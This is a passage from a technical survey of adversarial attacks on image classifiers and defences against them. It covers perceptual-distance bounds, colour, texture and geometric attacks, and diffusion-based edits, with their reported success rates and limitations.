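LPA was the strongest attack they had tried at the time. It cut the accuracy of the most robust ImageNet-100 model in their study to 2.4% and that of the most robust CIFAR-10 model to 9.8%. It also fooled the classifier on nearly every image where an $L_2$ attack or a small geometric distortion succeeded, while the sets of images on which those two succeeded overlapped only partly. However, participants in their human study saw a difference in 27% of LPA pairs and 9% of PPGD pairs, even though both attacks had the same LPIPS bound of 0.5. Part of LPA's extra strength therefore came with more visible changes.

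### Demiguise, which minimises the distance

An attacker can also minimise the LPIPS distance instead of fixing a bound on it. *Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the pixel norm in the Carlini–Wagner attack with LPIPS, computed with the VGG network. The attack minimises $\lambda D(x,x')+f(x')$, where $D$ is the LPIPS distance and $f$ is the penalty that reaches zero on success. The paper also tests variants that use PSNR and SSIM, and all three versions fooled the classifier every time. In the example images, the PSNR variant left obvious noise, and the SSIM variant left noise along the four edges.

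The LPIPS variant made much larger numerical changes, many of which resembled a shift in lighting or contrast. This fits how LPIPS works, since it discards the overall strength of the responses at each position, which is mainly what a change in contrast alters. Wang, Wu and colleagues also gave the classifiers the perturbations without the photographs. The classifiers assigned 73% to 87% of these perturbations the label of either the original or the adversarial image, compared with 36% to 48% of ordinary $L_2$ perturbations. The changes evidently contain structure that a classifier can recognise.

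Wang, Wu and colleagues added the same LPIPS term to two other attacks. The first, MI-FGSM, is a gradient attack that carries over part of each step into the next and often transfers well. Adding LPIPS raised its success rate on models other than the surrogate by about 10 to 30 percentage points. The second, HopSkipJump, uses only the labels that the target returns. Adding LPIPS raised its success rate on the classifier Inception-v3 from 69.1% to 99.1% but made almost no difference on three others. Images computed against classifiers also made object detectors, which locate and name the things in a picture, miss or mislabel something in up to 90% of cases. The paper reports no ordinary attack on the detectors for comparison.

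Replacing $L_2$ with LPIPS gave modest gains against simple defences. After JPEG compression, the LPIPS version of Carlini–Wagner fooled ResNet-50 in 85.1% of cases, compared with 82.1% for the $L_2$ version. When the defender instead reduced the number of brightness levels, the LPIPS version did worse on one of the four classifiers. The claim that the changes are invisible is supported only by selected pictures, without a human study.

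Later attacks reach low LPIPS distances even on models trained to resist attacks. *DASH* (2025) reports two versions of an attack, one that measures the change to the image with SSIM and one that uses LPIPS. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 classifier, both succeeded more than 99% of the time on average, including tests in which a filter cleaned the image first. Surprisingly, the SSIM version ended with the lower LPIPS distance, 0.0139 compared with 0.0155.

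### Perceptual adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training images and teaches the classifier to give the altered versions their correct labels. Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual adversarial training (PAT) does this within an LPIPS bound:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation has to run for every batch of images, so PAT uses Fast-LPA, an attack that needs less computation. Fast-LPA makes a single run, during which $\lambda$ grows from 1 to 10, and skips the final projection. PAT can be self-bounded or externally bounded. In the self-bounded form, the distance measure changes during training because it is computed by the network being trained.

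They tested the classifiers against five attack types that PAT had not used in training: $L_\infty$, $L_2$, changes to the coefficients that a JPEG file stores, small local shifts of pixels, and recolouring. The union accuracy counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every one of the five. The results on ImageNet-100 were:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Union of five attacks | PPGD | LPA |
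|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against $L_\infty$ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Against $L_2$ | 75.3% | 12.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| PAT, bounded with AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 31.1% | 1.6% |

PAT covers several attack types because LPIPS gives them similar distances when they are about equally visible. Pixel norms give them very different distances, so an $L_\infty$ bound large enough to include small shifts would also allow heavy noise. PAT is less robust to each attack type than a classifier trained only against that type. Under a recolouring attack, the specialised classifier kept 69.3% accuracy, while self-bounded PAT kept 45.1%. PAT also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16.5 points compared with normal training, which is a large loss if attacks are rare.

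A control experiment on CIFAR-10 showed that PAT's robustness depends heavily on the size of the training perturbations, as well as on the distance that limits them. Fast-LPA skips the projection, so some of its images exceed the nominal bound. When Laidlaw and colleagues restored the projection in self-bounded PAT, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%, hardly better than the 4.0% from plain $L_2$ training. They attribute the drop to the smaller effective bound, and training without projection at a bound of 0.4 instead of 0.5 gave a similar 4.9%. Bounding PAT with AlexNet and a larger $\varepsilon$ raised union accuracy to 27.8%, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.6%, compared with 94.8% for normal training.

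### When the distance itself is open to attack

LPIPS can assign a large distance to a barely visible change. If that distance exceeds the attack's bound, the attack excludes the changed image, and PAT never trains on it. LPIPS can also assign a small distance to a plainly visible change, which lets an attacker visibly alter an image while staying within the bound.

Ghazanfari and colleagues used perturbations that push LPIPS above 0.5. If one accepts that these perturbations are nearly invisible, LPIPS overestimates how different the images look. The cutoff of 0.5 is also doubtful, because participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study called most image pairs at that bound identical.

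Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed R-LPIPS as a remedy. While fitting the weights, they perturb one of the two distorted patches so that the metric disagrees with people's recorded choice, then adjust the weights to restore agreement. They leave AlexNet unchanged. On patches distorted by neural networks, the attack that had cut LPIPS's agreement with people to 68.4% left R-LPIPS's at 74.8%. Without an attack, the two metrics had nearly the same agreement on those patches, but on patches with traditional distortions such as noise and blur, agreement was lower with R-LPIPS (70.9%) than with LPIPS (74.6%). The improvement under attack is small, presumably because the weights can only scale the channels of a vulnerable network.

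Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS as the bound in PPGD and LPA. On CIFAR-10, the PAT model bounded with AlexNet had 9.8% accuracy under the original LPA and 0.2% under the R-LPIPS version. They conclude that R-LPIPS yields stronger attacks. But they kept the limit at 0.5, and their measurements show that the same perturbation has a much lower value under R-LPIPS than under LPIPS, so the same limit may permit larger changes. They show example images that they consider unchanged to the eye, but without a test of visibility, it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy comes from a looser limit.

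### Newer robust metrics

Two later approaches replace the network as well as the weights. Unlike R-LPIPS, the metric in *LipSim* (2023) has a certificate, a mathematical guarantee about how much a perturbation of limited size can affect it. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues start from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They retrain its image encoder to give a perturbed image nearly the same internal representation as the original, then measure the distance between two images by the angle between their representations.

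The comparison uses two datasets in which people chose which of two images was closer to a reference. BAPPS contains the small distorted patches collected for LPIPS, while NIGHTS contains larger synthetic images that differ in things like pose, viewpoint and the number of objects. The attacks changed each pixel value of the reference image by at most 4 steps on the 0–255 scale. The percentages are how often each metric agreed with people. DreamSim is a metric fitted to NIGHTS.

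| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Robust CLIP, fitted to NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but here it raised the CLIP encoder's agreement with people on NIGHTS, which had been 87.2% before the retraining. Croce and colleagues suggest that the retraining suppresses features that carry little meaning. The robust metric also helped to recognise pornographic images by their similarity to known examples. When an attacker perturbed such images so that the metric would classify them as safe, robust CLIP still detected 75.0% of them, compared with 35.2% for R-LPIPS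 and 4.2% for ordinary CLIP.

For limiting visible changes, however, BAPPS is more relevant than NIGHTS, because two pictures in NIGHTS can count as similar even when anyone could tell them apart. The best score under attack on BAPPS was 30.2%, while guessing would give about 50%. A metric can therefore robustly recognise similar content without robustly measuring small visible differences.

Some recent papers are therefore cautious about what a low score means. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean LPIPS of 0.067 for perturbations of up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. This is lower than the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the image, but a minority of the perturbations were still visible on close inspection. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limiting the largest change to any value cut the median LPIPS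 of one $L_1$ attack by about 68%, but the paper explicitly does not equate this with invisibility to people.

### Defences against unforeseen attacks

PAT aims for robustness to attack types that were absent from training, but Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, judge that PAT and similar defences do not achieve high robustness across attacks. They instead update a classifier whenever a new attack appears. They prove that, apart from a term for sampling error, the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the model's logits. They therefore add a training penalty equal to the largest distance they can find between the logits of an image and those of its perturbed version.

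On CIFAR-10, this penalty raised the union accuracy of a model trained only against $L_2$ from 1.24% to 31.27% across four attacks ($L_2$, $L_\infty$, small pixel shifts and recolouring). Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.2% to 89.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with PAT's, because Dai and colleagues used a larger network and half of Laidlaw and colleagues' $L_2$ bound. When they widened the test to twelve attacks, including artificial snow and kaleidoscope patterns, the best union accuracy in their comparison was 8.36%.

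A model updated to resist a new attack can lose its resistance to an old one. In one sequence without the penalty, accuracy under pixel shifts dropped from 54.5% to 11.2% after the model trained on $L_\infty$ attacks. With the penalty and a mixture of old and new attacks, the updated model reached a union accuracy of 34.9% after about 27 hours of training in total. Training from scratch on all four attacks reached 37.4% but took 61 hours.

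*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which covers models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, finds that gains in robustness level off as the training set grows. Claims about "unseen" attacks need a close look. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a paper on purification (cleaning an image before classification), uses the term for $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks on defences tuned against $L_\infty$. Success against those attacks would not show that a defence is robust to LPA or to a recoloured photograph.

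## Recolouring, fine texture and small geometric shifts

Besides general estimates of visible difference such as LPIPS, attackers can rely on specific facts about vision or objects. People barely notice noise on gravel, accept a wall in almost any colour, and overlook an outline that bends by a fraction of a pixel. Most attacks of this kind date from 2018 to 2022. Their success rates are for classifiers of that time, such as ResNet-50 and VGG-19, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how current models would perform.

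### Colour changes that people see poorly

The mildest colour attack keeps the Carlini–Wagner method and replaces only the measure of size. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, start from a plain green patch with RGB values (15, 240, 15). Random noise of up to 15 steps is visible if they add it to the green channel and invisible if they add the same noise to the blue channel, although the norm is the same in both cases. Their attack PerC-C&W therefore minimises

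$$\|\Delta E_{00}(x,x')\|_2+\lambda f(x'),$$

where $\Delta E_{00}$ is the list of CIEDE2000 colour differences, one per pixel, and $f$ is the usual penalty for not yet fooling the classifier. The search can change any pixel, and only the first term discourages visible changes.

The best $\lambda$ varies from image to image, and finding it takes many runs. A second version, PerC-AL, doesn't need $\lambda$. At each iteration, it takes a gradient step towards the wrong answer if the classifier is still right, and otherwise takes a step that reduces the colour difference. The image crosses the classifier's decision boundary repeatedly, and PerC-AL keeps the misclassified version with the smallest colour difference.

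On 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, both versions and the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack made the classifier Inception-v3 output a chosen wrong label every time. With the largest search budgets, the biggest change to any RGB value averaged 8.5 steps for Carlini–Wagner and 17.0 for PerC-AL, but the total colour difference was 114 for Carlini–Wagner and 57 for PerC-AL. These totals are equivalent to root mean square differences of 0.38 and 0.19 per pixel. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that CIEDE2000 differences below 1 are imperceptible and those between 2 and 10 are visible at a glance. By that rule, the change to a typical pixel was imperceptible under either attack, though an average can hide a few conspicuous changes.

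Zhao and colleagues therefore don't claim a dramatic improvement for small perturbations. The advantage matters more when the attacker wants a confident wrong answer. When Zhao and colleagues required the highest wrong logit to exceed the original class's logit by 40, the figures rose to 0.81 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.39 for PerC-AL. These stronger images still rarely transferred. PerC-AL's images fooled VGG-16 in 7.2% of cases and ResNet-152 in 2.4%, compared with 5.1% and 1.7% for Carlini–Wagner.

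The method does worst on smooth surfaces with little colour, such as an overcast sky. CIEDE2000 gives less weight to chroma differences between vivid colours, but this reduction is small for greys, and a smooth surface has no texture to hide the noise. The formula is also awkward to optimise. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses plain CIELAB distance instead, to avoid the extra computation.

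### One colour shift for the whole picture

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) allowed the change to be visible. They relied on the finding that people name objects by shape more than by colour, and so would still call a blue frog a frog. Their attack converts the photograph to HSV, a colour space with channels for hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful a pixel is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue values). It then adds one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, leaving value unchanged.

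The attack therefore searches over only two numbers, a hue shift and a saturation shift, at random and without gradients. The hue shift can take any value. The saturation shift starts at zero, and its permitted range widens with each trial, because very grey or garish pictures look unnatural. The search stops at the first misclassified image or after 1,000 trials.

On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of a VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, the first random hue was enough to fool the network. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4% for a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small pixel changes. Hosseini and Poovendran reported no distortion figures, though pixel norms would not have been very informative for such large changes.

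An attacker who can vary only two numbers has little control over which wrong label the classifier assigns. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) tried to force particular labels on ImageNet photographs, and the attack succeeded 1.2% of the time.

The colours look wrong because every object's hue shifts by the same amount. A third of a turn around the colour wheel makes grass blue, a blue sky red and skin green. Keeping the value channel constant doesn't preserve apparent brightness either, since pure yellow and pure blue have the same value but CIELAB lightness of about 97 and 32.

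Fazlija and colleagues abbreviate this attack to SemAdv. Some papers call it SemanticAdv, which is also the name of a different attack from 2019. In that attack, Qiu and colleagues use an image-editing model to change facial attributes such as glasses or a beard.

### ColorFool and the regions with expected colours

Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, shift colours separately for each region. A segmentation model first divides the photograph into regions. Four kinds count as sensitive, because odd colours there would catch a viewer's eye: people, sky, vegetation and water. For each region the attack draws a random shift in CIELAB's $a$ and $b$ channels and leaves lightness unchanged. The rules are:

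- People keep their original colours.
- Vegetation can move only within the range from green to yellow.
- Sky and water can move only within the range from green to blue.
- Everything else can take any colour.

Like SemAdv, the attack needs only the classifier's answers. It starts with weak shifts and strengthens them until the label changes.

ColorFool changed ResNet-50's label for 91.7% of 3,000 ImageNet photographs. Of the images made for ResNet-50, 34.8% also fooled ResNet-18 and 59.2% fooled the older and weaker AlexNet. SemAdv's less realistic images did slightly worse on ResNet-50 (88.9%) but transferred better, fooling ResNet-18 in 54.0% of cases and AlexNet in 76.9%. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the better transfer to SemAdv's large changes to every region, including those that matter most to the classifier.

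The ColorFool paper measured image quality with neural image assessment (NIMA), a network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph, without using the original for comparison. On ImageNet, ColorFool's images scored 5.24, unaltered ones 5.23 and SemAdv's 4.80. On a set of photographs of private places, ColorFool's images scored 5.22 and the originals 5.02. The attack can hardly have made the scenes more believable, so NIMA probably gives higher scores to attractive colours whether or not they suit the objects.

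The list of four leaves out many things whose colours people know, such as roads and lemons. The attack also depends on the segmentation model, and if the model labels a hand as part of a curtain, the attack may turn the hand purple. In a close-up portrait, the attack has little to work with because it can recolour only the background.

### cAdv and a network that colours photographs

cAdv, an attack by Bhattad and colleagues, gets believable colours from a neural network trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The network takes a photograph's lightness channel, a few colour hints and a mask that marks where the hints apply, and it returns the $a$ and $b$ channels. cAdv removes the colour from a photograph and recolours it with this network. It passes the classifier's gradient back through the network and adjusts the hints and the mask, without editing pixels directly, until the classifier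 outputs the chosen wrong label.

The attack keeps the result plausible by placing its starting hints where viewers expect a particular colour. It groups the pixels into eight clusters by colour and measures the entropy of the network's colour predictions in each. Entropy is low for a grey road, because the network predicts nearly the same colour every time, and high for an umbrella, which could be almost any colour. The attack takes 50 hints with the true colours from the lowest-entropy clusters, usually four of the eight, so it can recolour the umbrella more freely than the road.

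The attack got ResNet-50 to output the chosen label 99.8% of the time on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.448 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the 0.054 for Carlini–Wagner. Taking hints from more clusters keeps the colours closer to the original but makes the attack more fragile. After JPEG compression, 52.3% of the images still fooled the classifier when the hints came from one cluster, and 38.2% when they came from all eight. With 500 hints, the attack often produced unrealistic colours because it had to match them all and still mislead the classifier.

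An unconstrained version of the attack changes the colouring network's weights and uses no hints. The resulting pictures look plainly wrong, but they show which colours the classifier relies on. When the target was "golf cart", the attack tinted photographs green, like the lawns where golf carts usually appear. In a photograph of a car, it turned the grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the image "tench", a fish.

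### Natural Color Fool and colours from real photographs

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, object that ColorFool's sensitive classes come from its designers' intuition. They collected colour distributions from ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes, with 20 for each of 150 classes. The attack then works as follows:

1. Segment the photograph and pick one of the 20 distributions at random for each class present.
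2. Mix the distributions in proportion to the area of each class, which gives a target palette $H$ for the whole picture.
3. In CIELAB, compute a 3 by 3 matrix $T$ that gives the picture the average colour and the colour spread of $H$:

$$x'=T(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H,\qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^\top=\Sigma_H.$$

4. Try 50 random palettes and keep the one that misleads a surrogate model most.
5. Adjust each entry of $T$ by at most 0.2 with gradient steps. Repeat from step 1 ten times and keep the best result.

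Here $\mu$ is the average colour and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the three channels. Because the same $T$ applies to every pixel, the method matches the palette of the whole picture but only approximately matches that of each class. Objects that start with the same colour end with the same colour, so a face and a beige wall behind it will change together.

Yuan and colleagues compared several colour attacks on 1,000 photographs, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. One of them, ReColorAdv, applies a single colour mapping to the whole image and keeps the changes small. The table shows the share of images each classifier mislabelled. DeiT-S is a transformer, so its architecture is quite different from the others.

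| Images | ResNet-18 (surrogate) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| SemAdv | 93.4% | 46.9% | 37.0% | 22.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6% | 39.9% | 38.1% | 17.3% |
| cAdv | 100.0% | 40.8% | 41.2% | 30.4% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 27.8% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9% | 72.1% | 66.7% | 32.8% |

The first row is needed for comparison because the other rows include mistakes that the classifiers make even without an attack. ColorFool's 9.2% on DeiT-S, for example, is only 3.4 points above the error on unaltered images.

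Natural Color Fool transferred best in all three columns. Much of its success comes from the palettes. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the full attack fooled VGG-19 57.7% of the time. The rate was still 42.2% without the gradient steps and the repeats, but only about 19% with the gradient steps and no palettes. The attack's images had a technical NIMA score of 4.94, compared with 5.03 for unaltered images and 4.72 for cAdv. Given ColorFool's scores, the NIMA result is weak evidence that the colours look natural.

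### Noise in busy regions

Masking lets an attacker hide noise without changing an object's colour. In the earlier example of a smooth and a textured patch, random changes of 8 steps more than double the local contrast of the smooth patch but raise that of the textured one by only 2%, so the viewer sees slightly different gravel.

Zhao and colleagues added this effect to PerC-AL. They calculate the standard deviation in every 3 by 3 pixel square, scale the results to a weight $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, and multiply each colour difference by $1-\sigma$. The weighted difference is then zero in the busiest spots, so the attack moves much of its noise there. One weakness is that a clean outline, such as a roof against the sky, also has a high standard deviation, though it hides noise less well than gravel does.

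Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, use frequency instead. Low-frequency content is what remains of a picture after blurring, namely its broad shapes and shading. High-frequency content is the fine detail that the blur removes. Their attack, SSAH, separates the two with a wavelet transform. With the Haar wavelet that they chose, the low-frequency version $\phi(x)$ is easy to describe: it replaces every block of 2 by 2 pixels with the block's average. The constraint is a penalty on the change in these averages,

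$$D_{lf}(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_1.$$

Adding 8 to all four pixels in a block raises its average by 8 and incurs a penalty, but adding 8 to two of them and subtracting 8 from the other two leaves the average unchanged and incurs no penalty.

The other part of SSAH moves the image's features, the list of activations $f(x)$ just before the classifier assigns scores to classes. For a batch of photographs, it reduces

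$$\big[\alpha\, s(x',x)-\beta\, \min_{j}s(x',x_j)\big]_+,$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between two feature lists and the $x_j$ are the other photographs in the batch. The attack thus makes the image's features less like those of its original and more like those of the least similar photograph. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shrink as each similarity approaches its goal, and the square brackets set negative values to zero, so the attack stops pushing once it has succeeded. It needs no class labels, so an attacker can use it on pictures from categories that the classifier never learned.

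The CIFAR-10 results below are for attackers with full access to the classifier. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the network activations of two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. SSA is the same attack without the frequency constraint.

| Attack | Success | $L_2$ | FID | Low-frequency change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 1.28 | 27.86 | 0.34 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.39 | 8.23 | 0.11 |
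| PerC-AL | 98.3% | 0.86 | 9.58 | 0.15 |
| SSA | 99.96% | 0.29 | 5.73 | 0.07 |
| SSAH | 99.94% | 0.26 | 5.03 | 0.03 |

Moving the features accounts for most of the improvement in $L_2$ and FID. The frequency constraint mainly lowers the quantity it penalises. On ImageNet, SSAH had an FID of 3.90, compared with 11.56 for PerC-AL.

A fine checkerboard adds nothing to the constraint's penalty, whether it lies in a clear sky or a bed of gravel, so the feature term must determine where such patterns go. Luo and colleagues present the constraint as a way to keep noise out of smooth regions, and in their pictures the changes do lie mostly along edges. But SSAH could leave faint grain in a smooth region if that region influences the classification.

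### Borrowed texture

Bhattad and colleagues also built a texture attack, tAdv, which copies texture from a source photograph into the victim image. It represents texture as the correlations between channels in neighbouring layers of VGG-19, and changes the victim image until its correlations approach those of the source. The best source was a photograph of the target class whose features were already close to the victim's, while a random source left visible artefacts.

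tAdv produced the chosen wrong label on ResNet-50 98.0% of the time, with an average largest change of 0.198 on the 0–1 scale. A classification loss gives the search an extra push, but it is not always necessary. At a higher texture weight, the borrowed texture alone succeeded in 99.6% of cases. This fits other evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. If the attack runs too long or the weight is too high, the photograph starts to look like a painting.

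### Small geometric shifts

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced stAdv, an attack that moves pixels instead of recolouring them. It searches for a flow field, which gives every pixel $i$ of the new image a small displacement $(\Delta u_i,\Delta v_i)$. The displacement points to a place in the original, and the new pixel takes its colour from there. That place usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the four nearest ones:

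$$x'_i=\sum_{q} x_q\,(1-|u_i-u_q|)(1-|v_i-v_q|),$$

where $(u_i,v_i)$ is the place in the original and $q$ runs over its four neighbours. If a displacement of 0.3 pixels points from a pixel with value 200 towards one with value 40, the result is $0.7\cdot200+0.3\cdot40=152$. The formula has a usable gradient, so an ordinary optimiser can adjust the whole field.

The attack minimises a classification loss plus $\tau$ times a penalty for uneven flow. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), which builds on stAdv, the penalty is

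$$L_{flow}=\sum_i\sum_{j\in N(i)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_i-\Delta u_j)^2+(\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)^2},$$

where $N(i)$ contains the pixels next to $i$. It charges for differences between neighbouring displacements, not for the displacements themselves. Moving the whole picture one pixel to the right would cost nothing, while moving a single pixel on its own would tear the picture and be expensive.

This design provides some masking automatically. In a perfectly even sky, neighbouring pixels have the same colour, so moving them changes nothing and the attack can't add grain. At the edge of a roof, the step from 200 to 152 looks like a slightly softer or displaced outline. People are most likely to notice the distortion in straight lines and lettering, because they know what these should look like, but the penalty doesn't depend on which object is distorted.

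In Bhattad and colleagues' tests, stAdv fooled ResNet-50 every time when it had full access to the model. Only 5.2% of its images transferred to DenseNet-121 and 8.9% to VGG-19, compared with 28.6% and 31.0% for cAdv.

Later versions change what the flow field is applied to. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) looks for one field that works on many images, so the attacker doesn't need a new search for each. *SSTA* (2023) moves pixels only in the salient part of the picture, where the main object usually is.

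Each of these attacks replaces the norm bound with an assumption about viewers or scenes, and its typical failures occur where the assumption is false.

| Attack | Assumption | Typical or likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| PerC-C&W, PerC-AL | Some numerical colour changes are hard to see | Noise on smooth, greyish surfaces |
| SemAdv | Shape identifies an object, whatever its colour | Green skin, red sky |
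| ColorFool | Only people, sky, vegetation and water have expected colours | Odd colours on roads, fruit and wrongly segmented regions |
| cAdv | A colouring network produces believable colours | Unrealistic colours with too few or too many hints |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours from real scenes look natural in a new one | Objects of similar colour change together |
| SSAH | People overlook very fine changes | Faint grain on smooth surfaces |
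| tAdv | Texture from a similar photograph blends in | A painted look |
| stAdv | People overlook small, smooth displacements | Bent lines and lettering |

### Filters and detectors

Colour changes over large areas survive image filters much better than fine noise does. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested a detector that filters an image, for instance by JPEG compression, and flags it if the classifier's output changes too much. On photographs of private places, it caught 95% of images from a norm-bounded attack similar to PGD, 27% from SemAdv and 25% from ColorFool. This detector was designed for fragile noise, and one trained on oddly coloured photographs might catch more of ColorFool's images.

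JPEG compression raised VGG-19's error rate on images altered by Natural Color Fool, a colour attack, from 57.7% to 62.6%. Yuan and colleagues, who ran the tests, describe this as a boost to the attack, but compression also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 11.4% to 17.4%, which is enough to explain the whole increase.

Removing the colour altogether is a more effective defence. After conversion to greyscale, VGG-19 mislabelled 27.8% of cAdv's images and 26.7% of unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. This is as expected, because cAdv doesn't change the lightness channel. Natural Color Fool does, and VGG-19 still mislabelled 37.9% of its images. However, converting to greyscale more than doubles the error rate on unaltered images.

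Hosseini and Poovendran found a less computationally intensive defence against their own attack, SemAdv. Training VGG16 on colour-shifted copies of its training images raised its accuracy under the attack from 5.7% to 69.1% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 93.6% to 89.9%. They expected the network to remain vulnerable to other changes that preserve an object's identity.

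## Edits made through generative models

A generative model turns a list of numbers, called its code or latent, into an image. Training teaches it which combinations of pixels occur in real pictures, so most codes should decode to something that could be a photograph. An attacker can therefore search over codes $z$ instead of pixels:

$$\max_z\ L(\theta, G(z), y),$$

where $G(z)$ is the decoded image. The generator is supposed to keep the result plausible, so the formula contains no measure of visibility. A code can also change hair, lighting and background together, whereas a colour attack changes only colour. Stable Diffusion, the generator behind most of the attacks below, represents a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 values, with 16,384 numbers.

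The assumption can fail in two ways. Some codes decode to distorted pictures, and others decode to realistic pictures of something else.

### Changing the attributes of a face

SemanticAdv, the attack by Qiu and colleagues, relies on a network that edits faces. Suppose an attacker wants a face-recognition system to mistake a woman for someone else and chooses eyeglasses as the edit. The editing network computes internal features $f_1$ for the portrait as it is and $f_2$ for the portrait with glasses. The attack blends them,

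$$f^*=\alpha\odot f_1+(1-\alpha)\odot f_2,$$

and decodes the blend into a picture. Every entry of $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and each position in the features has its own weight. The attack adjusts these weights with the recognition system's gradient and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring weights. If all the weights are 1, the result is the unedited portrait, and if all are 0, it is an ordinary edit with glasses. Everything else lies between two believable pictures, though a blend of features need not decode to a believable face.

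Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) search over the attribute settings that the editing network accepts, such as how old the person looks, without altering the features directly. There are far fewer settings than blending weights, so it is easier to see what the attack changed, but the attacker has fewer ways to cause an error.

Both attacks can change the correct answer for an image. If the search adds a beard to a woman's portrait and a gender classifier changes its answer, many people might change theirs too. An edit that makes her look like her sister causes the same problem when the task is to recognise a person. Fazlija and colleagues list SemanticAdv among the attacks whose developers consulted human raters, and Joshi and colleagues' attack among those with no evaluation of image quality.

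### From a photograph to a latent and back

Most newer attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a clean latent $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so that little but noise remains at the last step $T$. A network learns to predict the noise from $z_t$, usually with the help of a text prompt. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, and decodes the final latent into pixels.

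To attack an existing photograph, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Invert. A deterministic version of the denoising process, called DDIM, can run backwards. It turns the photograph into a noisy latent $z_T$ from which the model can approximately reconstruct it.
2. Attack. Change $z_T$ with the classifier's gradient, or leave it alone and nudge the latent during denoising.
3. Decode. Denoise the latent, convert it to pixels and check the classifier's answer.

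Changing $z_T$ is expensive because the gradient has to pass through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. ACA, an attack from 2023, skips this calculation. As Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, it computes the gradient for the denoised latent $\bar z_0$ and multiplies it by a constant:

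$$\nabla_{z_T}L\approx\rho\,\nabla_{\bar z_0}L.$$

The gradient through the denoising steps can be approximated by treating the whole chain as if it merely rescaled its input. Gradient checkpointing instead stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest, which saves memory but takes longer.

### Keeping the content in place

A small change to $z_T$ can alter the whole scene, so the attacks include a way to preserve its content. DiffAttack penalises changes to the diffusion model's self-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the picture influences every other part and largely determine the layout. It also changes the maps that link the picture to the words of its caption, spreading attention away from the object so that the attack transfers better to other models.

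ACA searches near the latent obtained by inverting the original image and relies on the generator to keep the result natural. It bounds the norm of the change to the latent but sets no corresponding limit on the pixels. Fazlija and colleagues still count such attacks as unrestricted.

AdvPP, by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2024), states both aims as probabilities:

$$p_{adv}(x')\ \propto\ p_{vic}(x')\;p_{dis}(x').$$

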